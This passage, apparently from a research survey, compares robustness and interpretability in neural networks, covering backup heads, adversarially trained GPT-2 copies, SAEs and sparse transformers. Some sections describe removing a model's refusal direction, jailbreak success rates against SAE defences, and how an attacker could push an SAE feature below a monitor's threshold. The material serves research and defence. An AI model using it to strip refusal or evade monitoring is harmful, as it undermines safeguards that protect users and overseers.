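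The ranking scored 0.941 but still had mistakes at the top. Only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and six in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that nobody had labelled. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by another 0.90. Doing the same with random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average.

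The method also depends on removing the right components first. The known backups scored only about 0.40 when other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, were removed instead.

In practice, the backups were partly detectable in the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers gave a score of 0.93 without any ablation. This does not contradict the proof, which covers measurements of individual components, not comparisons between them. The known backups also had a combined direct effect of 0.57 before the removal, so they were already contributing to the output.

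Removing the name movers raised the backup heads' direct effect to 1.68. This increase replaced less than half of the 2.52 that the name movers had contributed. The remaining 133 heads compensated by a similar amount, as their combined direct effect went from −0.77, against the right name, to 0.39 in favor of it. A search limited to backup heads would therefore miss about half of the compensation.

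### Repair as the release of an opposing influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair is influence that was already present before the ablation. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the model's answer.

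Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of levels, or doses. A dose of 1 is its normal activation. A dose of −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later component, meaning how much the margin in favour of the right verdict fell when they gave that component its value from the opposite statement. They found that approximately

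E = own + gain × dose.

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and "gain" is the strength and direction of its response to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own is −0.33 on true statements and gain is −0.73, so its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who deleted the core would see the neuron's contribution rise and might conclude that it was compensating for the loss. On the dose account, the neuron was already opposing the verdict in proportion to the core's signal, and this opposition weakened as the signal did.

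Of the 81 later components tested, 68 fitted the formula with a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The model's weights alone partly predicted the size of the gain, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, which suggests that the connection is not an artifact of the experiment.

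The straight line is only an approximation. It predicted the contributions at two new doses, 0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gradual response within the normal range of activations than for an exactly constant gain.

The dose also varies between prompts in ordinary ablation. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the output of one name mover in GPT-2 Small with its average, the typical dose was close to 0, but the dose was outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs. These differences could explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

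In GPT-2 Small, ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond to the two name movers that served as the core. Seven of them fitted the formula, all with negative gains. Five of these were backup name movers, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. A head that suppresses the name the network is about to give had by far the largest gain in magnitude, −0.89. Of the three heads that did not fit, two hardly responded. The third had a curved response, which became linear once the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

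A component with a negative gain can still be a genuine backup. If A supplies 4 × dose in the opening example and B always supplies 4, the output stays at 4 as the dose falls from 1 to 0. Without B, the output would be 4 × dose. B's contribution is the difference, 4 − 4 × dose, which fits the formula with an own value of 4 and a gain of −4. B can replace A completely without opposing anything or changing what it supplies.

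The sign of a component's contribution in the intact network is more informative. The Gemma neuron's contribution is negative, so deleting the core releases an opposing influence. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small together supported the right name before any ablation, so they provide at least some spare capacity. Both kinds of compensation seem to occur, which fits the roughly equal split in Gong and colleagues' measurements.

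Gong and colleagues also provide independent evidence that backups respond gradually. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the backups' output rose to 104%, 108%, 111% and 115% of its normal strength, with no sign of a threshold. If other backups behave like this, researchers could look for them by weakening a component slightly, which keeps the network closer to its normal operation than deleting it would.

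### A behaviour with no compact backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup components. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models complete a sentence with a person or an inanimate cause. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", and "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". In GPT-2 Small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found circuits that reproduced at least 85% of the model's preference for the fitting kind of word.

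Removing only the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 6% in all four models. The rest of each network was still in place, so a working backup, compact or spread out, should have preserved more of the preference. Punzo and colleagues then removed each whole circuit and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best one they found had a faithfulness of 0.04%. They caution that their search could have missed redundancy spread over a very large number of connections, or a backup that appears only with other data or another measure.

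The experiment was also a harder test for backups than the one on name movers. Wang and colleagues removed heads at the last step of the process, so the backups could still read the information that the name movers normally use. The animacy circuits include early steps, such as the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, and without these a backup may lack the information it needs. Punzo and colleagues also replaced each removed signal with the signal from the opposite sentence, which resembles a dose of −1, not 0. A backup would therefore have had to outweigh false evidence as well as replace the missing evidence. Removing only the last steps of the animacy circuit, with neutral replacements, would make the comparison fairer.

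### The cost of finding backups

The name-mover circuit was still interpretable despite its redundancy. Researchers identified the backups, worked out what they copy and measured when they become important. But the redundancy made it unreliable to ablate one component at a time, or take gradients, in the intact network alone.

If researchers already know the primary components, checking for backups takes about twice as much computation as ordinary ablation. In GPT-2 Small, it takes 283 forward passes instead of 141. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, Gong and colleagues' two rounds of measurement took six minutes on a single GPU, compared with three for one round. Finding backups for the backups would require another round after each new removal.

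Ablating components together takes far more tests if researchers don't know where to start. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every possible combination is infeasible. Measuring direct effects can narrow the search. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by tracing which heads directly affect the logits. But a component that works mainly through later layers may have little direct effect, so this method can miss it.

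Redundancy also makes the explanation longer. Eight of the 26 heads in the name-mover circuit are backups. An explanation of how the intact network completes the sentence can omit them with little loss of faithfulness, but they are needed to predict what the network will do after an intervention. This affects any study that measures readability by circuit size, including comparisons of networks before and after adversarial training, because a small and faithful circuit may be only one of several routes to the same answer.

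## A matched comparison of robust and standard language models

Most of the evidence that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret comes from images, and it may not apply to text. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that in some kinds of data, people cannot recognise the patterns that survive an attack.

The closest test in language models is *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, in which Elimadi compared robust and standard copies of GPT-2 Small. The robust copies had cleaner features by several measures. Their circuits were also smaller, but only when Elimadi required a circuit to reproduce at least 90% of the model's behaviour.

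### How Elimadi matched the models

Elimadi took the published GPT-2 Small and trained seven copies further on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy trained normally. The other six minimised

(1 − α)·L_clean + α·L_attacked,

where L_clean is the loss on ordinary text and L_attacked is the loss under attack. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, so the attack works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. It applies ten steps of PGD to every token's embedding. The largest allowed move was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, and α was 0.2 or 0.5.

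The altered embeddings usually do not match any real token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on simplified transformers, why training on them should still help against attacks made of real tokens. Elimadi measured robustness only against changes to embeddings.

Before comparing the models' internals, Elimadi checked that the seven copies could still do the name task from the previous section, in which the model names the person who receives something. All seven preferred the right name on 99.4% to 99.6% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 99.7% for the original model.

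A second check ruled out models that resist only weak attacks. In an early trial, a model Elimadi trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step attack. A robust copy passed the check only if its losses under the two attacks differed by at most 0.10 nats (the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms). Four of the six copies passed.

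For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the copy that the attack harmed least, which was trained with the largest moves and α = 0.5. The attack raised this copy's loss by 0.362 nats, compared with 1.642 for the standard copy. On average, the attack therefore divided the probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 in the robust copy and 5.2 in the standard one.

### Cleaner features

Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features on activations from about two-thirds of the way through each network. The reconstruction error was 1.1601 for the standard copy and 1.1293 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The gap was consistent across three SAEs per model. It grew to about 12% when Elimadi rescaled every token's activations to the same length, so larger activations in the standard copy cannot explain it.

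The robust copy also used fewer features on the name task. It had 1,196 active SAE features at the names and the final word, compared with 1,612 in the standard copy. In the robust copy, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the standard copy. But these are 23% and 21% of the active features, so the attribution was not concentrated in a smaller fraction of the robust copy's active features.

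Across the six robust copies, the number of active features fell steadily as resistance to the attack increased. All six had lower SAE error than the standard copy, but the error was lowest in a copy of intermediate robustness.

Elimadi confirmed the trend without an SAE by measuring how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the most variable direction to the least. It fell off faster in the more robust copies. But stronger correlations between neurons would also produce a faster falloff, and they could explain the lower SAE error here, as in the robust image networks. An SAE with nearly random directions would again be a useful control.

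The SAE results also control for competence less well than the circuit results do. Elimadi matched the copies on the name task but measured SAE error on general web text, where the robust copy may have lost some abilities. The robust copy did do worse on a second task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The score, which is the probability of later years minus that of the other years, was 0.671 for the standard copy and 0.442 for the robust one, and it tended to be lower in copies that resisted the attack better. The robust copy's activations may therefore be easier to compress partly because they contain less information.

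### Smaller circuits at high faithfulness

Researchers usually treat smaller circuits as more interpretable (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). Elimadi measured circuit size by counting connections, of which GPT-2 Small has 32,491 in total.

The method for finding circuits, EAP-IG, compares each prompt with a corrupted version in which the two names have swapped places. It scores a connection by multiplying the change in its signal by the gradient of the output, averaged over five steps between the two versions. The k connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit. They keep their normal signals, while all the others get signals from the corrupted prompt. If Y is the logit difference between the right and wrong names, the circuit's faithfulness is

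F = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupted) / (Y_intact − Y_corrupted).

For example, if Y is 4 in the intact network and −4 when every signal is corrupted, a circuit with Y = 2.8 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 85%.

Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the last, and recorded the smallest that reached each level of faithfulness. To see whether the training text mattered, Elimadi trained a second pair of models on FineWeb, another collection of web text.

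| Model | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, main comparison | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Robust, three other qualifying copies | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard copy's advantage at 70% reversed in the FineWeb pair, but the robust copies' advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in every comparison.

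*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures a circuit's size as a share of all possible connections. By that measure, a 95% faithful circuit takes up about 49% of the standard copy and 6% of the robust one. A circuit that includes half the network explains very little. The robust circuit is a better starting point for an explanation, but its 2,000 connections are still too many for anyone to follow one by one.

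### Why cleaner features need not mean smaller circuits

An SAE describes what a layer contains, while a circuit describes how the network computes it. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.01 to the same feature. The layer then contains one clean feature, but a circuit needs 95 heads to reproduce 95% of it. A single head could also write four overlapping features, which would be hard to separate, but the circuit would need only that head.

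Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, similarly found that a component's apparent role can differ from its effect on the task. In Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter language model, some heads attend strongly to the right name, as name movers do. Ablating the top five raised accuracy on the name task by 7 percentage points, while ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. Xu tested three models on four tasks, and no two of the 12 combinations had the same main cause with a similar effect. The experiments did not involve SAEs or robust models, but they show why Elimadi had to measure circuits separately.

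They also suggest that a result from one task in one model may not generalise. Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, which conflicts with Elimadi's 99.7%. Elimadi's figure fits better with the strong preference that Wang and colleagues measured in the same model.

It is still unclear why the circuits differ only at high faithfulness. The standard copy seems to get its last few points of faithfulness from thousands of weak connections. Adversarial training might remove these connections, much as it removed faint features in Elimadi's toy networks and dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory.

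The two copies may also differ in how strongly they prefer the right name. Xu found that ablating one group of heads in OLMoE, another language model, cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 without lowering accuracy. Elimadi matched the copies on accuracy, so the robust one could have lost many small contributions to the logit difference and still chosen the right name. Its circuit would then be smaller because it has a smaller logit difference to reproduce. Comparing the logit differences of the intact copies would test this.

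### How large is the difference?

The full faithfulness figures for the main pair show a smaller gap than the connection counts suggest.

| Connections kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 connections, the copies are only four points apart in faithfulness. The number of connections needed to reach 90% still differs fourfold because the standard copy's curve is nearly flat from 1,000 to 8,000 connections. The tested sizes are also widely spaced, so if faithfulness rises steadily between them, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 at 90% and from 4 to 16 at 95%.

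Adding connections can lower faithfulness. The robust copy's faithfulness falls from 97% with 2,000 connections to 92% with 4,000, possibly because the method also keeps connections that make the right name less likely. If we require faithfulness to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust copy needs 8,000 connections and the standard one 16,000. This reduces the robust copy's advantage at 95% from eightfold to twofold, but its fourfold advantage at 90% is unchanged.

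The year task offers little support. Both copies reach 90% with 256 connections. To reach 95%, the robust copy needs 2,000 connections and the standard copy needs 8,000, but the standard copy reaches 94% with 2,000. Elimadi also does not count this task as a fair test, because the robust copy is worse at it.

The six robust copies are also not independent replications, because Elimadi compared them all with the same standard copy. If that copy needs an unusually large circuit, every comparison is off in the same direction. Elimadi did not repeat the standard training with a different random seed, so the only check on this is the FineWeb pair, whose standard copy needed half as many connections at 95%.

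Elimadi also searched for circuits on a single set of 200 prompts, and EAP-IG is sensitive to the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran EAP-IG on resampled prompts for three language models, including GPT-2 Small. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, and found an average of 0.561. At that level, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit's size could be more stable than its exact connections, but nobody has checked this for Elimadi's models.

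Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits for two groups of wordings shared almost no connections. A small circuit for a few wordings may therefore explain little about how the model handles the task in general. Making models sparser, which tends to give more compact circuits, did not clearly solve the problem.

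EAP-IG was the only method that worked well enough to use. Elimadi also tried the newer EAP-GP, but it performed poorly on both copies, perhaps because of a programming error. Ranking connections by score does not guarantee the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three components in which removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing a particular pair leaves a faithful circuit with one component. The counts are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit, and they could exceed it by more in one copy than in the other.

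Finally, the robust copy could have a smaller circuit and more backups outside it. Elimadi looked for backups with co-ablation, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithfulness. A better test would be to remove each copy's 95% faithful circuit and measure what the rest of the network can still do.

### Refusal in adversarially trained models

Earlier research found that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations, so removing that direction makes the model much more compliant.

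In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained against attacks on its embeddings, and one given latent adversarial training, in which the attack changes activations in a hidden layer. For each model, they measured how much of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests lies along its two main directions. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how often the model still refused.

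| Version | Variance along first direction | Variance along second direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Attacks on embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Attacks on a hidden layer | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Latent adversarial training made the model's representation of refusal more compact, which should make it easier to study, but did not protect refusal from removal. The gap between 17% and 20% is within the margin of error. The version trained on embedding attacks, the kind Elimadi used, resisted removal much better, but its representation of refusal was slightly less compact than the ordinary model's. Elimadi's finding of simpler representations may therefore not extend to refusal.

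Researchers have also protected refusal by deliberately spreading it over several directions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found in a small OLMo model that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that encodes refusal in several directions, so that the model can still refuse after losing some of them. Anyone monitoring such a model through a single refusal direction could miss part of the behaviour. Redundant directions therefore create the same conflict as redundant neurons.

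Spreading refusal across a model's components does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods, none of them adversarial. In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning and a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested. Jailbreaks from one test set succeeded 31.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and never after training on pairs. No method, in any of the three models they studied, produced refusal that was widely spread, left general ability intact and could still be corrected with small, targeted edits.

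## Designs chosen for interpretability or safety, and what they do to robustness

Researchers can also test the relationship in the other direction, by making a network easier to interpret and then measuring its robustness. If robustness also improved, developers could get both properties from the same change.

### Penalising large gradients

An early example predates the 2018 gradient pictures by a year. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy gradients and vulnerability to attack were related problems. They trained networks to have small gradients by minimising

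L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²,

a form of training that dates from 1992. A small change δ to an image raises the loss by at most about ‖∇ₓL‖ × ‖δ‖. If training shortens the gradient from 10 to 1, a change of length 0.1 can add about 0.1 to the loss instead of 1, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same over that distance.

On images of digits and letters, the penalised networks were robust to attacks designed for other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks against large attacks. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks based on their own gradients. Some of these attacks turned a digit into what looked like the target digit, and people rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found the gradients easier to interpret. Their accuracy tests used single-step attacks, so we can't tell how the networks would do against AutoAttack.

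### Features with a single meaning

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether features are more robust when each has one meaning. They started with a ResNet-18 trained without labels by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images.

Two methods made the features easier to interpret. The first repeated the training with a ReLU on the outputs, so that no output could be negative. Most outputs were then zero, and each output responded almost only to images of a single class. The second left the original network unchanged and fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to its outputs.

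They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, with a fraction of the labels wrong, and tested it on correctly labelled images.

| Dataset and features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, original | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-100, non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 54.5% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
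| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.4% | 51.3% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, non-negative | 52.8% | 52.3% | 44.9% |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of its labels are wrong, because the errors are spread evenly over 99 other classes and the right label is still 11 times as common as any particular wrong one.

These results concern mistakes in the training data, not attacks, corruption or lost units. The SAE rows also use the same network as the original rows, so the SAE made it easier to train a good classifier on the network's outputs but did not make the network more robust.

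The tests with noisy images are closer to tests of corruption robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with random noise or natural shifts in the data. Both kinds of interpretable feature gave higher accuracy than the original features, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise.

This seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos, who found that networks did better on corrupted images when their units were less class-selective. Zhang and colleagues measure whether a unit has a single meaning by the share of the images activating it that belong to its most common class, which is close to class selectivity. But Zhang and colleagues changed only the features that the classifier receives, while Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network. Selective units may be useful at the end of a network and harmful earlier, which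 researchers could test by changing selectivity in one layer at a time.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using a single neuron that can store either x₁ or x₁ − x₂. The correct label says which of the two features is larger. They prove that x₁ alone separates the classes better once at least 25% of the labels are wrong, if we measure separation as

(difference between the class averages) / (σ₀ × σ₁),

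where σ₀ and σ₁ are the spreads of the two classes. However, doubling all of a neuron's values halves this measure without making the classes any harder to tell apart, so the 25% threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The sign of x₁ − x₂ also gives the right label whenever the features differ. Their simulation is better evidence. With 40 features and 20 dimensions, overlapping features gave higher accuracy on clean data but lower accuracy when the labels or inputs were noisy.

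A larger test did not find this benefit in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when up to half of the labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than probes on the raw activations.

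Kantamneni and colleagues tuned a penalty on the size of the ordinary probe's weights, which also limits overfitting. Some of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from restricting the classifier, which can be done without interpretable features. Kantamneni and colleagues also used tasks with only two possible answers, where labels that are 50% wrong contain no information, so they could not reproduce the extreme conditions in which SAE features helped image classifiers most.

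### Fine-tuning with a fixed list of features

An SAE can also restrict how a network changes during training. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, can classify images without further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet improves its accuracy on that dataset but tends to make it less robust to shifts in the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this loss of robustness by making the model reuse the features it already had.

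They trained an SAE on the original model and kept it fixed. For each image, let Δr be the change in the model's activations during fine-tuning and Δs the change in the SAE's feature strengths. One penalty is

‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²,

which discourages changes that the SAE's directions cannot describe. A second penalty discourages features that were inactive for that image in the original model. The model can still strengthen or weaken active features. It originally mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, for example, and corrected this by strengthening its pirate-ship feature while keeping a weaker schooner feature.

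They compared this with a simpler penalty, ‖Δr‖², which weights all directions equally. The shifted test sets include sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four shifted sets | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
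| SAE penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

The simple penalty accounts for 5.4 of the 5.5 points gained on the shifted sets, so the robustness comes almost entirely from limiting how much the model changes, whether or not the directions are interpretable. Morelli and colleagues call the SAE's additional gain marginal. The SAE helped more on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the original model is weak and has to change more. It scored 38.1 on the shifted data, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty, but its score varied by about 1.6 between training runs.

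The main advantage of the SAE is that developers can see which features fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened. Using the SAE does not reduce the model's accuracy or robustness, and the finished model runs without it.

### Putting an SAE inside a language model

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer of a running model with the SAE's reconstruction of them, so later layers received only the information the SAE captured. They left the model's weights unchanged.

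In tests on six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one automated jailbreak attack and from 19% to 10% for another.

Sparser SAEs protected the model better. In Gemma-2-9B, attacks designed for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 features at once, and 21.2% when it used about 310. The SAE's layer mattered even more. These attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with one at layer 35, compared with 77.3% without an SAE.

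At layer 5, however, the SAE raised the rate of harmful answers to 12.2% even without an attack. The middle layers offered a better balance between protection and side effects. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the measured benefit depended on the judging method. The average attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with one automated judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% with another, while a third method showed no meaningful difference.

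One of the two attacks relies on gradients, and an SAE can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Saiyed and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their results, because they did not block the gradients and the attack that doesn't use gradients also became less successful. But when attacks designed for the SAE version ran for three times as many steps, their success against the original Llama model rose from 24% to 64%. An attacker who knows about the SAE may therefore be able to overcome some of the protection by running the attack for longer.

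It is also unclear whether the protection depends on the features being interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with nearly random directions, which would make a good control. If these SAEs protected a model equally well, the benefit would come from passing activations through any sparse bottleneck, much as a simple penalty explains most of the benefit for CLIP.

### The robustness of the tool that reads a network

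A robust network can have a fragile interpretation. Suppose a monitor flags a request as dangerous whenever an SAE feature exceeds 0.5, and the feature's strength is 0.6. An attacker who lowers it by 0.2 evades the monitor. If the network combines this feature with many others, its answer may hardly change, so testing the network's outputs would not expose the problem.

Saiyed and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that small input changes can manipulate SAE features, which makes those features less reliable for monitoring. An SAE could therefore help protect a model when placed inside it but still be easy to fool when used only for monitoring.

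Some methods produce clean saliency maps by averaging gradients over many slightly different images. Ross and Doshi-Velez warned that this smoothing can hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels, so that the map looks stable while the network remains easy to attack. Developers therefore need to attack the network and the interpretability tool separately and then together, since an attacker may want a harmful answer that the tool also fails to detect.

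### Networks with few connections

Developers can train a network whose computations are easier to follow, instead of adding a tool to an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most weights to be zero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a feature over many other neurons.

They trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations in most parts of the network, so that about one in four was nonzero.

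"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that kept the loss at 0.15 (a typical probability of about 86% for the right token) with everything else held at its average activation. The resulting circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

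The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

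Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

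Their evidence on robustness comes from trick inputs for one task, in which the sparse model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Long nested lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

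These tests show that an interpretable circuit can help people find a network's weaknesses. To learn whether sparse weights make a network more or less robust to attack, researchers would need to compare matched sparse and ordinary models under the same standard attacks.

Weak evidence suggests that sparse models may be less robust to losing units. Removing a sparse model's small circuit for a task severely damaged performance, while removing GPT-2 Small's name movers hardly affected the name task because backups took over. The comparison is imperfect because Gao and colleagues removed whole circuits, whereas the name movers are only the last step of their circuit. Gao and colleagues also found some components in the bracket circuit that seemed redundant. Ablation curves for matched sparse and dense models would show whether sparse weights leave less redundancy.

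Gao and colleagues are also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing model. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction. A developer could run the ordinary model, which needs less compute, and study the sparse one, but would have to check that the translation is still accurate under attack.

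### An activation function that favours single neurons

A much cheaper change is to replace the function that each neuron applies to its input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1. Large values therefore suppress small ones. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A network can thus send a stronger signal by putting a feature in one neuron than by spreading it over four.

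In blinded tests, the new activation function raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the function made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. An extra LayerNorm restored their performance, but perhaps only by amplifying weak signals that were still spread over many neurons, so some features may have become harder to find. The function also discourages models from spreading a feature over many neurons, which can protect the feature when one neuron fails. A natural test of robustness would therefore be to remove neurons and measure how much performance drops.

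### Comparing the designs

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on adversarial training, dropout and width.

| Design | Robustness gained | Change in interpretability | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large gain against attacks; little against corruption | Clearer gradients and generated images; smaller GPT-2 circuits at high faithfulness | Often lower accuracy; ten-step PGD needs about 11 times as many passes | Strong for robustness and gradients, weak for circuits |
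| Dropout | Protects against losing units, up to about the rate used in training | Fewer nameable neurons in one network, clearer neurons in others | Small loss of accuracy in an image network; worse language models | Moderate for robustness, mixed for interpretability |
| Extra width | Helps toy models against attacks; a wider final bottleneck helped image networks mainly against noise | Less need for overlap, but possibly more features to study | Doubling every layer's width roughly quadruples the weights | Good in toy models, weak in real ones |
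| Sparse weights | Unknown; may reduce robustness to lost units | Circuits about 16 times smaller on simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation | Good for small circuits, almost none for robustness |
| SAE bottleneck | Fewer successful jailbreaks | Later layers receive a sum of known directions | Extra computation and, at some layers, worse behaviour | Moderate for the tested attacks, weak for the cause |

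The drawbacks and benefits of these designs don't simply add up when developers combine them. For example, dropout leaves less room for separate features, but extra width may restore some of it.

### Do the two goals support each other?

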